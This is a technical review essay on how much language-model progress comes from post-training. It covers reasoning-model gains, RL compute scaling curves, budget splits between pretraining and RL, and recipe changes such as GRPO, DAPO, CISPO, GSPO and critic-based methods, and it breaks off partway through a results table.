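A reasoning model could beat its base model because it reasons better or because it reasons for longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lets researchers roughly separate the two effects because it can answer with extended thinking on or off. Epoch AI divided the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) with thinking on by the CEG with it off, and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Since the two factors multiply, equal shares of a 10× gain would be about 3.2× each.

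Even with thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, working through problems in the answer itself. Epoch AI mentioned this as a source of uncertainty but did not adjust its estimate.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford corrected for answer length. He plotted Claude 3.7's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote and found that they lay close to a straight line. He then compared Claude 3.5's score with the point on that line for an answer of the same length. He attributed the gap between them to RL and the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

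| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Gain from longer answers (percentage points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The straight line can't hold everywhere, because scores can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and Claude 3.5 was already close to 0% on Mock AIME. Ord reports that with S-shaped curves, the part due to RL is still substantially smaller than the part due to length.

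Ord's percentages are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's even split, which divides a compute factor instead of percentage points. But his correction for length is clearly needed. His first column of gains, which are modest, comes closer to measuring how much the model improved at a fixed inference budget.

The gain from longer answers in Ord's second column still depends on training. Claude 3.7 used up to 30 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, and Ord says RL taught it to use them productively. Nobody has shown that Claude 3.5 would have gained 28 points on MATH just by writing longer answers. A developer who wants this gain therefore needs extra compute both in training and for every answer. The evidence for either split is also thin, since both come from the same two models and the same guess about how they are related.

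Ord expects most future gains to need longer answers too, partly because he argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* disputes his reading of the trend. Larger tasks cost more whether a person or a model does them, so the post measures a model's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same work. If a new model does better at the same fraction, its improvement doesn't depend on inference scaling.

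This is a good objection to comparisons in which newer models also take on longer tasks. It is weaker against Ord's analysis of the two Claude models, because the maths problems stayed the same while the cost of answering them rose as much as 30-fold. That cost could still be small next to a person's wages, in which case the extra tokens would matter little to a buyer, though they would matter more to an AI company with a fixed number of chips.

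### From a single gain to a yearly rate

If introducing reasoning training gave a 10× gain, the annual rate of progress still depends on how often such steps arrive and how much developers can improve each one afterwards. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and the first version of o1 four months later. A 10× gain every four months would compound to an implausible 1,000× a year. If nothing comparable followed for three years, the same gain would average 2.2× a year.

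The trend since then suggests more than a single jump, which would have lifted scores once and left them rising at the old pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that three of four measures of capability began to rise faster around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Recent RL training has not focused on that setting, but the index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The faster rise also reflects larger RL budgets and longer answers.

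Dividing Ho's best guess of 10× a year for training as a whole by the older pretraining estimate of nearly 3× gives another rough estimate for post-training, a little under 4× a year. But with the pretraining figure held fixed, the 80% interval that Epoch AI reports for his guess implies anything from no post-training progress to about 19× a year. Ho had also raised his guess to account for post-training, so the result mostly reflects his own judgement.

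An informal estimate of 3× a year for post-training, attributed to Anthropic, is close to this remainder. No calculation seems to have been published for it, so the agreement means little. The estimate is easy to confuse with a 2025 guess of about 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, a 2026 post, quotes as an estimate for algorithmic progress in general.

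In risk-assessment work for the organisation SaferAI, Lifland and colleagues tried to derive a yearly rate of gain from individual techniques. They wanted to know how much more capable a leaked or openly released model would become as people found new ways to enhance it. They took about 18 techniques published between May 2020 and October 2023, most of them from the 2023 survey, and adjusted each gain to an imagined average task. For example, they lowered the gain for WebGPT, a model that answers questions using a web browser, from 20× on question-answering to 8× because it would help less on other tasks.

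Techniques overlap, so multiplying all the gains together would exaggerate the total. Within each of the five kinds, the forecasters estimated by hand how well each new technique combined with earlier ones. They then sorted the five resulting gains from largest to smallest and combined them as

$$\text{total CEG} = C_0 \times C_1^{M} \times C_2^{M^2} \times C_3^{M^3} \times C_4^{M^4}$$

with $M = 0.6$. At $M = 1$ the gains would multiply in full, and at $M = 0$ only the largest would count. The total grew by about 10× a year. The forecasters called the value of 0.6 arbitrary, and other values that they considered defensible gave anything from 4× a year (at 0.3) to 40× (at 0.8).

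The formula may overstate the gain. It gives a gain in the tens of thousands when applied to the forecasters' own figures for October 2023. Yet they thought it practically impossible for enhancements to bring GPT-2 up to GPT-4's level at competitive programming, so they put the gain for GPT-2 on that task at less than 10,000×. The later techniques also tended to use more compute per answer, which accounts for some of the apparent progress. The forecasters expected techniques they had missed to roughly offset this, but had no data to check.

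They described the result as very rough, and the techniques behind it predate reasoning models. Even an accurate historical rate might not last, because enhancements may have diminishing returns on any one base model. Davidson and Houlden (2025) raise the same possibility in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. In that case, new base models would sustain post-training gains, and a rate measured across several generations of models would overstate the gains that better post-training could bring to any one of them.

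Lifland and colleagues concluded that the field needed experiments that apply different enhancements to the same base model. Hugh Zhang's June 2026 experiment came close to this with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. After fine-tuning and RL, GPT-2 nearly matched a model with over 100 times its pretraining compute. A 100× gain from post-training over those seven years would average just under 2× a year, slower than the usual estimate for pretraining.

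That average is a poor guide to recent progress, since most of the improvement could have come after 2024. GPT-2 was also trained on solutions from a newer model, which were unavailable in 2019. Part of the gain therefore comes from distillation, and the factor of 100 excludes the compute used to train the newer model.

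## What does more reinforcement learning compute buy?

OpenAI's o3 beat o1 on maths, science and coding tests, but OpenAI also trained it with ten times as much compute, which Epoch AI takes to mean RL compute. To work out how much of such an improvement came from better methods, we need to know how much the extra compute would have helped with the old methods. Scaling laws let us estimate this for pretraining. There was little comparable work on RL for language models until the autumn of 2025, when two groups published fitted curves. The groups disagree about whether RL has a ceiling.

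### A curve that levels off

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out how scores rise during RL. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 maths problems, 1,000 of which they held back for testing. Every 100 steps the model attempted each held-back problem 16 times, and they recorded the share of correct attempts. They then fitted an S-shaped curve:

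$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R(C)$ is the score after $C$ GPU-hours of RL, and $R_0$ is the score at the start. $A$ is the performance ceiling, which the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point. A better method can raise $A$, or it can approach the same $A$ with less compute by lowering $C_{\text{mid}}$ or raising $B$.

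They tested the curve's predictions on their largest run. They fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, excluding the erratic first 1,500, and then continued the run to 100,000. The later scores closely followed the prediction, towards a ceiling of 64.5%. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse when fitted to the same part of the run, giving a ceiling of 100%.

Other runs passed similar tests, including one on Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model from Meta, which was extrapolated from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. But all of these tests extend a run by a factor of two or three, less than the tenfold step from o1 to o3. The method also works only for stable recipes. A version of GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours as more rollouts hit the length limit, and a curve fitted to its early scores does not predict this.

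### Spending more or changing the method

Two of the fitted curves show the difference between spending more and changing the method. The runs behind them used nearly the same recipe, but one updated the model on batches of 768 rollouts and the other on batches of 2,048. The smaller batch has a ceiling of 61.0%, a steepness of 1.92 and a midpoint at 2,542 GPU-hours. The larger has a ceiling of 64.5%, a steepness of 1.70 and a midpoint at 10,909. If both start from a score of, say, 30%, the formula gives these results:

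| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Batch of 768 | Batch of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 45% | 33% |
| 5,000 | 54% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 46% |
| 20,000 | 60% | 55% |
| 50,000 | 61% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

Compute increases down each column of the table, and the method changes across each row. With the smaller batch, going from 2,500 to 10,000 GPU-hours adds 14 points, and the next 90,000 GPU-hours add about 2.

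The larger batch looks worse than the smaller one until somewhere around 40,000 GPU-hours. It needs 3.6 times as much compute to reach 55% and 2.2 times as much to reach 60%, but the smaller batch never reaches 62%. The change therefore has no single efficiency gain, since it is a loss at the two lower target scores and an infinite gain at the highest. Pretraining comparisons also depend on scale, but here an early result is wrong even about which batch size is better.

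### What moved the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues first changed one feature of a baseline recipe at a time, mostly in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Several changes seemed to raise the ceiling. One of the biggest effects came from using higher-precision arithmetic in the model's final layer, which lifted the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. The software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the higher precision reduces this mismatch. Replacing the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates, also raised the ceiling by a large margin. Dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time helped as well.

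They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time the ceiling barely moved, and all the estimates fell within the error margin of about two percentage points, which they had measured by repeating an identical run three times. Even the numerical repair, worth nine points on its own, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other changes were in place, though it still helped on Scout.

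The individual choices did affect speed. Going back to the older loss function, for example, cut the steepness from 2.01 to 1.77. If the midpoint stayed the same, the newer loss would save about 9% of the compute needed to reach 80% of the total gain, and about 18% of the compute needed to reach 95%. These savings are useful, but a developer would need many of them to match the 3× a year improvement in pretraining.

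The two sets of tests probably disagree because several of the changes fix the same instability, so making one leaves less for the others to improve. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap among pretraining improvements. The short runs may also have been too short to distinguish faster learning from a higher ceiling. On ScaleRL's curve, a run has made only about 70% of its eventual gain after 4,000 GPU-hours, so estimating the ceiling from that point requires extrapolation.

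Khatri and colleagues are inconsistent about the way a recipe overlaps generation with training. In their abstract, they list it among the choices that mainly affect speed, but in their appendix, they call it one of the few that shift the ceiling. The ceilings they measured were similar, which supports the claim in the abstract.

The changes that raised the ceiling most reliably were bigger batches, longer rollouts and bigger models, all of which use more compute per step. Increasing the batch size to 2,048 raised the ceiling from 61.0% to 64.5%, and raising the length limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 had the same effect. The larger model, Scout, had a ceiling of 71% and passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Because these changes all need more compute, it is harder to separate better methods from greater spending. Learning that large batches eventually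 give better results is an improvement in method, but only a developer with 40,000 GPU-hours can use it.

### Larger models learn faster, up to a point

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, varied the size of the model instead of the recipe. They ran GRPO on the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using about 50,000 maths problems. Their measure is the share of held-out problems that the model gets wrong, $L$, and they fitted

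$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

where $C$ is RL compute, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $K_{\max}$ and $N_0$ are constants. $E(N)$ sets the level of the line for each size, and $k(N)$ sets how fast the model learns. If $k$ is 0.1, ten times as much RL compute removes about 21% of the remaining errors, so a model that got half the problems wrong would now get 40% wrong.

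Larger models learned faster, but the advantage shrank with size. Up to 32 billion parameters, larger models did better with the same amount of RL compute. The 72-billion-parameter model at first did worse than the 32-billion one for the same compute, because each step uses more compute and it therefore gets fewer steps. The comparison leaves out the compute used for pretraining, so it is most useful to someone choosing among existing models.

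This formula has no ceiling below a perfect score, so taken literally, it implies that enough RL would eliminate every error. Khatri and colleagues had the same problem when their power law put the ceiling at 100%. The early part of an S-curve can look much like a power law, so the two results may not conflict, but extrapolating far from this formula would be unwise.

Tan and colleagues also tested reusing problems, as might be necessary when good ones are scarce. With the total amount of training fixed, a 7-billion-parameter model did about as well when it saw each problem 25 times as when it saw each one once, but at 100 repeats it overfitted. Training raised scores on other maths tests but hardly at all on code and science questions, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

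### Dividing a budget between pretraining and RL

A developer starting from nothing has to pay for pretraining as well as RL. Testing many ways of dividing a budget would be extremely expensive with language models, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess. They pretrained small models to predict the next move in human games and fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. They then ran RL on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move matched the solution. Starting RL from different points in pretraining, at four model sizes, gave them 36 runs to compare. One formula fits them fairly well:

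$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

The term $f(L)$ is the score after a reference amount of RL compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$. It depends only on the pretraining loss $L$, and a lower loss gives a higher score. The term $g(N,T)$ is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It grows with the number of pretraining tokens $T$ and, more weakly, with the number of parameters $N$. Ten times as many pretraining tokens raised the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points.

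Good pretraining therefore gives a model a higher score and makes the score rise faster during RL. As a result, an unchanged RL recipe gives better results on a newer base model, so some apparent progress in RL may be progress in pretraining.

On a small budget, nearly all the compute should go to pretraining, because RL achieves little with a weak model. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Shen and colleagues also used the formula to pick the best model size for each budget. RL's best share was then about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model was best, and 28% where a 680-million-parameter model was best. Scores change little if RL's share is within a few percentage points of the optimum.

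The pattern has some support outside chess. Shen and colleagues applied RL to 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained mostly on mathematical text. They found that checkpoints with longer pretraining again improved faster during RL and scored higher after it.

Shen and colleagues say their percentages are not predictions for language models. A chess model needs a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and no knowledge of the world, and its puzzles have exactly one right answer. Predictions of the largest models from the smaller ones were typically off by nearly 5 percentage points, compared with 2 for predictions of a single missing run. The largest compute budget was also only about $10^{21}$ operations, roughly 100,000 times below the frontier.

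SemiAnalysis estimates that frontier labs now use much more compute for post-training than for pretraining, which would put them far above a 28% share. The labs and the chess results could both be right, because in chess the two stages train the same skill, whereas labs use RL for skills that web text barely covers, such as carrying out a long task with software tools.

### Ord's 10,000-fold figure

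Ord's estimate that RL needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both plot accuracy on AIME against compute on a logarithmic scale, over a 100-fold range. Over that range, more inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so RL needs about four factors of ten to match the gain from two factors of ten of inference.

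A later OpenAI chart covering both o1 and o3 shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. This fits Ord's estimate that raising accuracy from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000× as much RL compute. Taken at face value, the chart readings imply something more like 4,000× to 7,000×, which Ord rounds up. Small errors in the slope change this factor greatly because the slope is in the exponent. If the RL line were twice as steep, the factor would fall from 10,000 to 100.

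Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes this its main objection. ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as GRPO's on comparable tests, and OpenAI had little reason to save RL compute when it was a small part of the total. Epoch AI acknowledges that the two recipes ran at much smaller scales than o1 and o3. ScaleRL's curve also flattens out. By the formula above, about four times the compute takes it from a fifth to four fifths of its total gain, after which little gain remains.

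That is hard to reconcile with a steady rise over four orders of magnitude, unless something kept raising OpenAI's ceiling. Larger models, harder problems or longer answers could each have done so, but OpenAI's presenters did not explain the chart. If this guess is right, Ord's line reflects a whole development programme, including its improvements in method, and is weak evidence of what happens when a developer runs one recipe for longer.

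Epoch AI agrees with Ord that, for tasks a model can already solve with enough attempts or thinking, more inference often seems cheaper than more RL. But it argues that RL also enables models to do new tasks that no amount of inference would have made possible. A comparison on a single maths contest can't measure the value of that. The new tasks usually need long answers, so they are expensive at first, although Epoch AI expects the cost of a given capability to keep falling quickly.

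### How little a reward tells the model

Ord's other argument concerns information. In pretraining, every token is a small lesson, because the model finds out which word actually came next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that can convey at most about 17 bits. In RL the model may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether the answer was right. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in that verdict is

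$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 bit when $p$ is one half, 0.81 bits at 25% and only 0.08 bits at 1%. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord puts the loss at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 in the information available per hour of training.

The arithmetic is correct, but bits are a poor measure of how much a model improves. At one bit each, the rewards for R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts contained at most 660 kilobytes of information, yet training on them raised the model's accuracy on AIME about fivefold. Part of the rise came from longer answers, but the model learned to write those from the same rewards. All of the information in the rewards is about solving maths problems, unlike most of what a model learns in pretraining.

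Scarce information also doesn't explain why RL's curve is less steep than pretraining's. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining to learn the same thing, its curve would be further to the right but have the same slope. For the slope to be lower, that multiple has to grow as training goes on.

If rollouts get longer during training, scores could improve less with added compute. Suppose rollout length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, roughly as it did for R1-Zero. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. If scores rise with the logarithm of the number of steps, this alone halves the gain from each tenfold increase in compute, compared with rollouts of constant length. A recipe that keeps rollouts short would avoid part of this loss.

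### Running out of cheap increases

Poor returns didn't matter much while RL was cheap. How much a tenfold increase in RL adds to the whole training bill depends on where RL starts:

| RL compute before the increase, relative to pretraining | Growth in total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09× |
| 10% | 1.8× |
| Equal | 5.5× |
| 8 times as much | 9× |

In 2025, Epoch AI considered how soon growth in RL compute would have to slow. OpenAI had released o3 only four months after o1, with ten times the RL compute. The largest training runs used more than $10^{26}$ operations, and Epoch AI estimated that R1's RL used about $6 \times 10^{23}$, or 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months from there, it would catch up with the largest runs within a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about 4×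 a year.

The starting point was uncertain. Khatri and colleagues estimate that RL for R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining compute. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1%, although it had first been trained on R1's answers. But at these growth rates, a fivefold error in the starting point would move the date by only two to four months.

The first sign that the limit was close came in July 2025, when xAI showed a chart at the launch of Grok 4 that suggested its RL compute had already matched its pretraining compute. Ord thought the other leading labs were not far behind, and expected perhaps one or two more cheap jumps.

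Labs disclose too little to show exactly when growth slowed, or whether it followed Epoch AI's schedule. SemiAnalysis's estimate suggests that it has slowed by now. If post-training already takes more than half of the compute, its share can't double again. The modest share of RL in Olmo 3's training suggests that developers outside the frontier may still have room to increase theirs.

If RL compute grows 4× a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, compared with four months between o1 and o3. If each tenfold increase still raises scores by about the same number of points, progress from added compute alone should now be about five times slower than it was between those two models, and any faster progress has to come from better methods.

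## Which changes to the training recipe saved compute?

In chip time, an RL run costs roughly

$$\text{updates} \times \frac{\text{rollouts}}{\text{update}} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{rollout}} \times \frac{\text{chip time}}{\text{token}}$$

Since early 2025, developers have published ways to reduce each of these four factors. The larger gains are mostly between twofold and fourfold, and nearly all come from tests on models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Several are measured in training steps instead of compute, which favours methods that use more compute per step.

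### Dropping the critic

Before R1, most RL on language models used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict an answer's final reward from the part written so far. If the prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.6 after one line of working, the tokens in that line get credit for the improvement. But the critic is usually about as large as the language model. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the critic roughly doubles memory use and adds computation.

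GRPO drops the critic and uses the group's average reward as the baseline instead. Most open-source developers switched to it after R1, because it was simpler and they had found critics unreliable. But the switch also wasted compute in a new way, on groups in which every rollout gets the same reward.

### Groups with no signal

If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts is all correct or all wrong with probability

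$$w = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | Wasted groups, 8 rollouts each | Wasted groups, 16 rollouts each | Wasted groups, 64 rollouts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | practically none |
| 25% or 75% | 10% | 1% | practically none |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

At a success rate of 5%, about two thirds of groups of eight rollouts are useless because every rollout fails. Filling a batch with useful groups therefore takes about three times as many rollouts as it would if every group were useful. Larger groups are less likely to be useless, but each takes more compute. Going from 8 rollouts per group to 16 raises the number generated per useful group from about 24 to 29, although each useful group then contains twice as many rollouts.

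The average success rate of a training set is a poor measure of how many rollouts are wasted. If the model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, the average is 50% but every rollout is wasted. Waste also tends to grow during training as the model masters more problems.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, deals with this through dynamic sampling, which keeps generating groups and discards the uniform ones until the batch is full. When the developers added their improvements one at a time to GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, dynamic sampling came last and gave the largest gain, 8 percentage points on AIME 2024. Training also reached the same score sooner with it than without it. The system still has to generate the rollouts it discards, but *DAPO* argues that they need not add much time if the chips would otherwise sit idle until the longest rollout finished.

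Avoiding such problems in the first place takes less compute. For *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the Chinese company MiniMax started with several hundred thousand maths problems and removed duplicates, proofs and other unsuitable ones. It then had a strong model attempt each remaining problem ten times and kept only those with a success rate above zero and below 90%, which left nearly 50,000. A similar filter also helped Khatri and colleagues. But a problem that is too hard early in training may be useful later, so developers have to keep revising the selection during a long run.

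### Tokens that the update drops

Because generation is slow, developers often make several updates from one batch of rollouts. *DAPO* generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and made 16 updates from them. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the rollouts. PPO and GRPO allow for this with the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities,

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

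and maximise

$$\min\big(r_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ usually 0.2. Once an update has made a rewarded token 20% more likely, the token stops contributing to the gradient. This prevents the model from changing too much based on one batch.

Clipping restricts rare tokens most. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes it from the update, while one at 0.9 has no effective limit. If rare tokens can't become more likely, the model's rollouts become more similar, and more groups give no training signal. *DAPO* raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which added 2 points in the same series of tests.

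MiniMax found that the tokens dropping out included "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often begin a change of direction in the reasoning. Its method, CISPO, caps the ratio but keeps the token. Each token contributes

$$\min(r_t,\ 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\; A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

to the update. Lambert describes the cap as a trade: the update becomes slightly biased, but less noisy. On Qwen2.5-32B, with DAPO's training data, CISPO matched DAPO's score in half as many steps.

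That test made 16 updates per batch, so ordinary clipping had many chances to drop tokens. A recipe that reuses its data less should gain less from CISPO, the newer loss function that Khatri and colleagues adopted. Within their full recipe, CISPO saved less than a fifth of the compute. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that MiniMax kept CISPO for agent training.

### Long wrong answers

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each rollout, then over the rollouts. With $\ell_{i,t}$ for the loss on token $t$ of rollout $i$, and $|o_i|$ for the rollout's length, GRPO uses the first of these formulas and DAPO the second:

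$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t} \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{\sum_i |o_i|}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}$$

GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length, so each token in a wrong 10,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in a wrong 1,000-token answer. Training therefore does little to discourage long failures, which also take the most compute to generate. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) argues that this bias may explain some of the growth in answer length that others had taken as a sign of better reasoning. The paper also reports the same division by length in several popular open-source implementations of PPO.

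Dr. GRPO modifies GRPO by removing the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer, without lowering accuracy. The final recipe, which used Dr. GRPO, trained a 7-billion-parameter model in 27 hours on eight A100 chips.

The length correction probably accounts for most of the saving. When answers are scored only as right or wrong and a group of up to 16 contains both, the standard deviation of the rewards is between 0.24 and 0.5, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of problems by a factor of about two at most. In DAPO's tests, averaging the loss over all tokens added only 1 point, though it made training more stable.

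Developers can also cut off or ignore answers that run too long. MiniMax stops generating when 3,000 tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99, a sign that the model is repeating itself. DAPO's second-largest gain, after dynamic sampling, was 6 points from leaving truncated rollouts out of the update, so that the model wasn't penalised for sound reasoning that hit the length limit.

### Two programs, two probabilities

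The program that generates rollouts and the one that updates the model can assign different probabilities to the same token, which distorts the ratio $r_t$. When MiniMax began training M1, the two sets of probabilities had a correlation of only about 0.9, and rewards did not rise. The company traced most of the error to the model's output layer. Using 32-bit arithmetic there raised the correlation to about 0.99, and training began to work.

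Expressing this as a percentage saving makes little sense, because without the repair the compute achieved nothing. The benefit depends heavily on the model, since MiniMax did not see the problem in smaller models with a conventional design. Khatri and colleagues found that it also depends heavily on the rest of the recipe.

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), or GSPO, which Alibaba used for its Qwen3 models, takes another approach. It replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer, their geometric mean over its $T$ tokens:

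$$s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right)^{1/T}$$

If one token in a 1,000-token answer has a ratio of 5 and the others have a ratio of 1, then $s$ is 1.0016, so a single numerical error has little effect. Lambert notes that GSPO and CISPO came from companies training large mixture-of-experts models, which are prone to such errors.

GSPO's tolerance also lets the training program skip recalculating the probability of every token before an update. This probably saves little compute. Recalculating takes one forward pass through the model, and the update takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes. If generation takes 80% of the GPU time and these two steps take the rest, skipping the recalculation saves about 5% of total GPU time.

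It is less clear why GSPO is stable. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested GSPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B with and without the sequence-level weights, and the learning curves mostly overlapped, so the benefit may come from clipping whole answers instead. *HISPO* (2026) also objects that GSPO's single ratio for a long chain of reasoning can't distinguish its parts.

### Waiting for the slowest rollout

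In a synchronous system, all the chips wait until the last rollout in a batch is complete. Agent tasks vary greatly in length, so the wait can be long. If each chip generates one rollout at a time and the slowest rollout takes three times as long as the average, the chips are busy for a third of the time. An asynchronous system avoids this wait by starting new rollouts immediately and updating the model with whichever ones have finished. In this example, that could make generation up to three times as fast. This saves only chip-hours, since each rollout takes as many operations as before.

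The disadvantage is stale data, because the model may be updated several times during a long rollout. Weighting each token by the full ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled would correct for the change in that token's probability, but a few very large weights can dominate the update. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) explains that capping the weights reduces this noise but introduces a bias.

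Hou and colleagues remove the most outdated tokens altogether. Their method, Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization (SAO), compares the current model's probability for each token with the one recorded during generation, and weights the token by

$$f(r_t) = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}} < r_t < 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For maths problems with a Python tool, SAO kept ratios between 0.7 and 6. It also generates only one rollout per problem. A GRPO group can't enter training until its slowest rollout finishes, and by then the others are out of date.

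On Qwen3-30B-A3B, ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, while SAO trained stably for around 1,000. SAO beat ordinary GRPO by 13 points on AIME 2025, but most of that lead came from discarding stale tokens, which raised GRPO's score by 9 points when added to it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, SAO beat the version of GRPO that discards stale tokens by 2.8 points, or 14 problems. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used SAO in its agent training, which shows that the method can run at large scale but not how much compute it saved there.

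### Bringing the critic back

With one rollout per problem, SAO has no group average to compare against, so it needs a critic. Hou and colleagues update the critic twice for every model update, freeze its attention layers and skip tool output when assigning credit. A running average of recent rewards would have taken less compute than a critic, but it performed worse. They also found that the critic had to be pretrained on a large amount of data. *Li²SAO* (2026) treats this pretraining as SAO's main bottleneck, since a critic without it gives poor estimates early in training.

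Faulty training recipes may explain some of the critic's bad reputation. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, looked for causes of instability by training a small model on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve. Ordinary critics predicted rewards below 0 or above 1, even though every reward was either 0 or 1. Some learned partly from their own earlier predictions, which made them seem more accurate than they were. Rescaling the advantages in every batch to a standard size also amplified noise once the model had little left to learn.

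The corrected recipe matched or beat Dr. GRPO on models with 1.5 billion to 30 billion parameters, using one rollout per problem while Dr. GRPO used 16. Both methods generated the same number of rollouts because Dr. GRPO covered fewer problems per batch. The gain is therefore in learning per rollout, and training the critic takes additional compute.

In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, a study from Scale AI, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested when training a critic is worth the extra compute. They did more than 1,200 training runs, of which 96 used language models and the rest used small networks for simulated control tasks. In each setting, PPO and GRPO started from the same model and used the same rule for stale tokens and the same number of rollouts per update. They differed in how they calculated the advantage and how many rollouts they gave each problem.

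PPO estimates each token's advantage from the final reward and the critic's predictions, and a setting $\alpha$ controls the balance between them. The final reward is a noisy guide to the value of any one token, while the critic's predictions are less noisy but can be wrong. For the first token of a long answer, the final reward has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, which is 51% when $\alpha$ is 1.5, 14% when it is 0.5 and almost nothing when it is 0.1.

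The table gives average test scores in percent. The maths runs trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 400 steps. The terminal runs trained a 4-billion-parameter agent for 200 steps. The agent had up to 64 turns to complete each task by typing commands.

| Setting | Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | PPO, $\alpha$ = 0.5 | PPO, $\alpha$ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
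| Maths | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
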